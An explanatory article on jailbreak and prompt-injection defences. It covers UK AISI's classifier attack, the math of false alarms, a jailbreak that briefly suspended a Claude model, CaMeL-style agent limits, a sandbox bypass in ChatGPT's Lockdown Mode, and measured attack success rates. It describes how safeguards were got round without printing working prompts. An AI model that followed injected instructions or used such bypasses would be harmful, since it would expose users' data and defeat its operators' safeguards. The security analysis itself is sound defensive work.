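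A few hundred dollars is very little for an attack on one of the strongest defences in use, but that figure leaves out most of what the attack required. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. If a company closed each account after 100 blocked messages and blocked half of the 660,000 messages, the attacker would use up 3,300 accounts, which would be a serious obstacle for one person, though perhaps not for a government.

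The same experiment is awkward for adversarial training, because the refusals the chatbot had learned in training were easier to break than the separate classifier. The attack worked only against the classifier, so UK AISI needed another jailbreak to get past the refusals. It used a basic one that a person had found, and says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

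### Five thousand false alarms

A stricter classifier can catch more attacks, but it also blocks more harmless messages, which vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose a chatbot receives one million messages, 100 of which are attacks, and its classifier catches 95 of the attacks. If the classifier also wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless messages, it blocks about 5,000 of them.

The share of flagged messages that really are attacks is

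$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{s\,q}{s\,q + f\,(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of all messages that are attacks, $s$ the share of attacks that the classifier catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate. With $q = 0.0001$, $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.005$, the result is about 1.9%. The classifier is right about 99.5% of all messages, but of every 50 people it blocks, about 49 have done nothing wrong. To make half of the flags correct, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to less than one in 10,000 without missing more attacks.

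A second, more careful classifier can help if it looks only at the messages that the first one flagged. If it wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones and misses 5% of the attacks, the system as a whole blocks about 100 harmless messages and still catches 90 attacks. (That assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since a harmless message that looks suspicious to one may well look suspicious to the other.)

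Closing an account after a single flag would be a bad rule, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% an ordinary user gets about one flag in every 200 messages. A program that sends hundreds of thousands of test messages gets far more flags. UK AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations, because a better classifier that judges each message separately may do little against an attack like UK AISI's.

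When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it chose to accept many false alarms. It set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless but close to forbidden hacking tasks, and made this "safety margin" larger than for any earlier model. As a result, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches material in the margin rather than anything very dangerous.

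The jailbreak that led to Fable's suspension in June came from researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case it got the model to write code showing how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic says this remained within the safety margin, and that all eight other models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

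Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Retraining a chatbot would probably have taken much longer. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and customers got Fable back the next day. But the 99% figure applies to one known technique, much like the low attack success rates that trained defences achieve on attacks from their training data. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

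OpenAI warned customers that the added checks on GPT-6 Astra might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

### Limits on what an agent may do

A developer can also assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed and limit the harm it can do. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, splits the work between two language models. One writes a short program to carry out the user's request but never reads the untrusted material. The other reads that material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks that record against fixed rules before it sends or changes anything.

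For example, a user might ask for a summary of twelve emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward a password-reset message. The first model writes a program that fetches the emails, has the second model summarise them and shows the result. The program contains no step that sends mail, and nothing in the emails can add one. The hidden instruction may still fool the second model and spoil the summary, but it can't cause the password-reset message to be forwarded.

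This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so a new wording gives the attacker no advantage. But the first model has to know the necessary steps in advance. If the user writes "do what Anna asks in her email", it can't plan the work without learning what Anna wants. Somebody also has to write the rules, and make them strict enough to stop attacks without requiring the user to approve actions too often.

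OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, an optional setting for people who handle very sensitive information, is a blunter version of the same idea. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, it restricts connections to outside services and limits or turns off features such as live web browsing, file downloads and agent mode. This leaves few ways for an injected instruction to send data out, but users give up many of the features that make an assistant useful.

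In autumn 2026 the security firm Check Point found a way round it, through a fault in the part of ChatGPT that displays previews of web pages. The preview runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area meant to keep its content away from everything else, but Check Point found that some content could get out. An attacker could have used this to steal data, show the user a fake login window or deliver malicious software. OpenAI has since fixed the fault.

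The bypass relied on an ordinary software mistake, which was fixed in the ordinary way. Such limits have the advantage that programmers can find a faulty permission and change it, whereas nobody can point to the line in a language model that makes it obey a stranger's email. But TechRadar quotes Check Point's warning that companies must also secure everything around the model, and a large application has many places for such mistakes.

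### Minutes, hours and dollars

UK AISI has jailbroken every model it has tried to, but doing so has become much harder in some areas. Xander Davies, who works on its attacks, compared two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to jailbreak with an already public technique, and the second took more than seven hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference in expert effort at 40-fold.

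Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, thinks models have become more resistant to attacks mainly because companies invested in classifiers and in extra training against attacks. He doesn't think greater intelligence alone explains the improvement. In a public competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness. Protection is strongest where companies have spent the most. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for the biological requests its developer cared most about and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies has seen much less progress on models whose weights are public, since an attacker can alter the weights and remove the safeguards.

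In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Six hours of work by an expert team will deter someone who wants a quick answer, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal group that expects to profit.

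*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a cheaper and more standard test gave different results in July. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,000 random attacks and another 500 guided by experts, and ran them on four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons or hacking.

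| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,200 |

FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard because all the techniques were public. After 1,500 failures, the true success rate of such attacks could still be about 0.2%, and experts who invent new techniques may do better. The comparison does show that two companies had stopped attacks that worked hundreds of times on their competitors' models. But an attacker can use the least protected model that is capable enough for the purpose, so the gap limits how much the stronger safeguards protect other people.

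None of these tests separates the effect of the chatbot's training from that of the classifiers around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer, because the company ran its main jailbreak tests without the production classifiers. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, then tested it with attackers it had not used in training. Some of these held long conversations and changed their approach after each answer. In that test, a model passed only if it withstood every one of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than its predecessors, and OpenAI also reports that it refuses fewer harmless requests.

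This is the most relevant result so far on full-scale adversarial training, because the attackers could adapt and differed from those used in training. But it comes from the developer. Astra also differs from earlier models in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to adversarial training.

OpenAI reports that 0.21% of indirect prompt injection attacks succeeded against Astra in the company's own automated test, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, a roughly 18-fold reduction. The improvement was smaller in a test with 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, where the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, roughly threefold. The two tests count success differently, but that explains little of the difference in improvement. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt in the Gray Swan test would have fallen from about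 2.1% to 0.6%, which is still less than fourfold. Training and testing with related automated attackers probably makes the improvement look larger than it is against outside attacks.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are lower still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the rate in a Gray Swan test was 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The 2.0% can't be compared exactly with Astra's rate, which is about four times as high, because the two companies evidently didn't run identical tests. Anthropic's system card gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 20% after 15 attempts, where OpenAI gives 27%. The "solved" in the headline goes too far. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be about 2%, and attacks succeeded in about a third of the scenarios in Anthropic's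 coding test when the added safeguards were off.

As universal jailbreaks become rarer, companies have more reason to ask how much damage each one can do. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, each jailbreak is scored from zero to three on how much the attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first score counts most, and it is zero if the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools. If Anthropic is right that eight other models could write the same code, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks would score very low.
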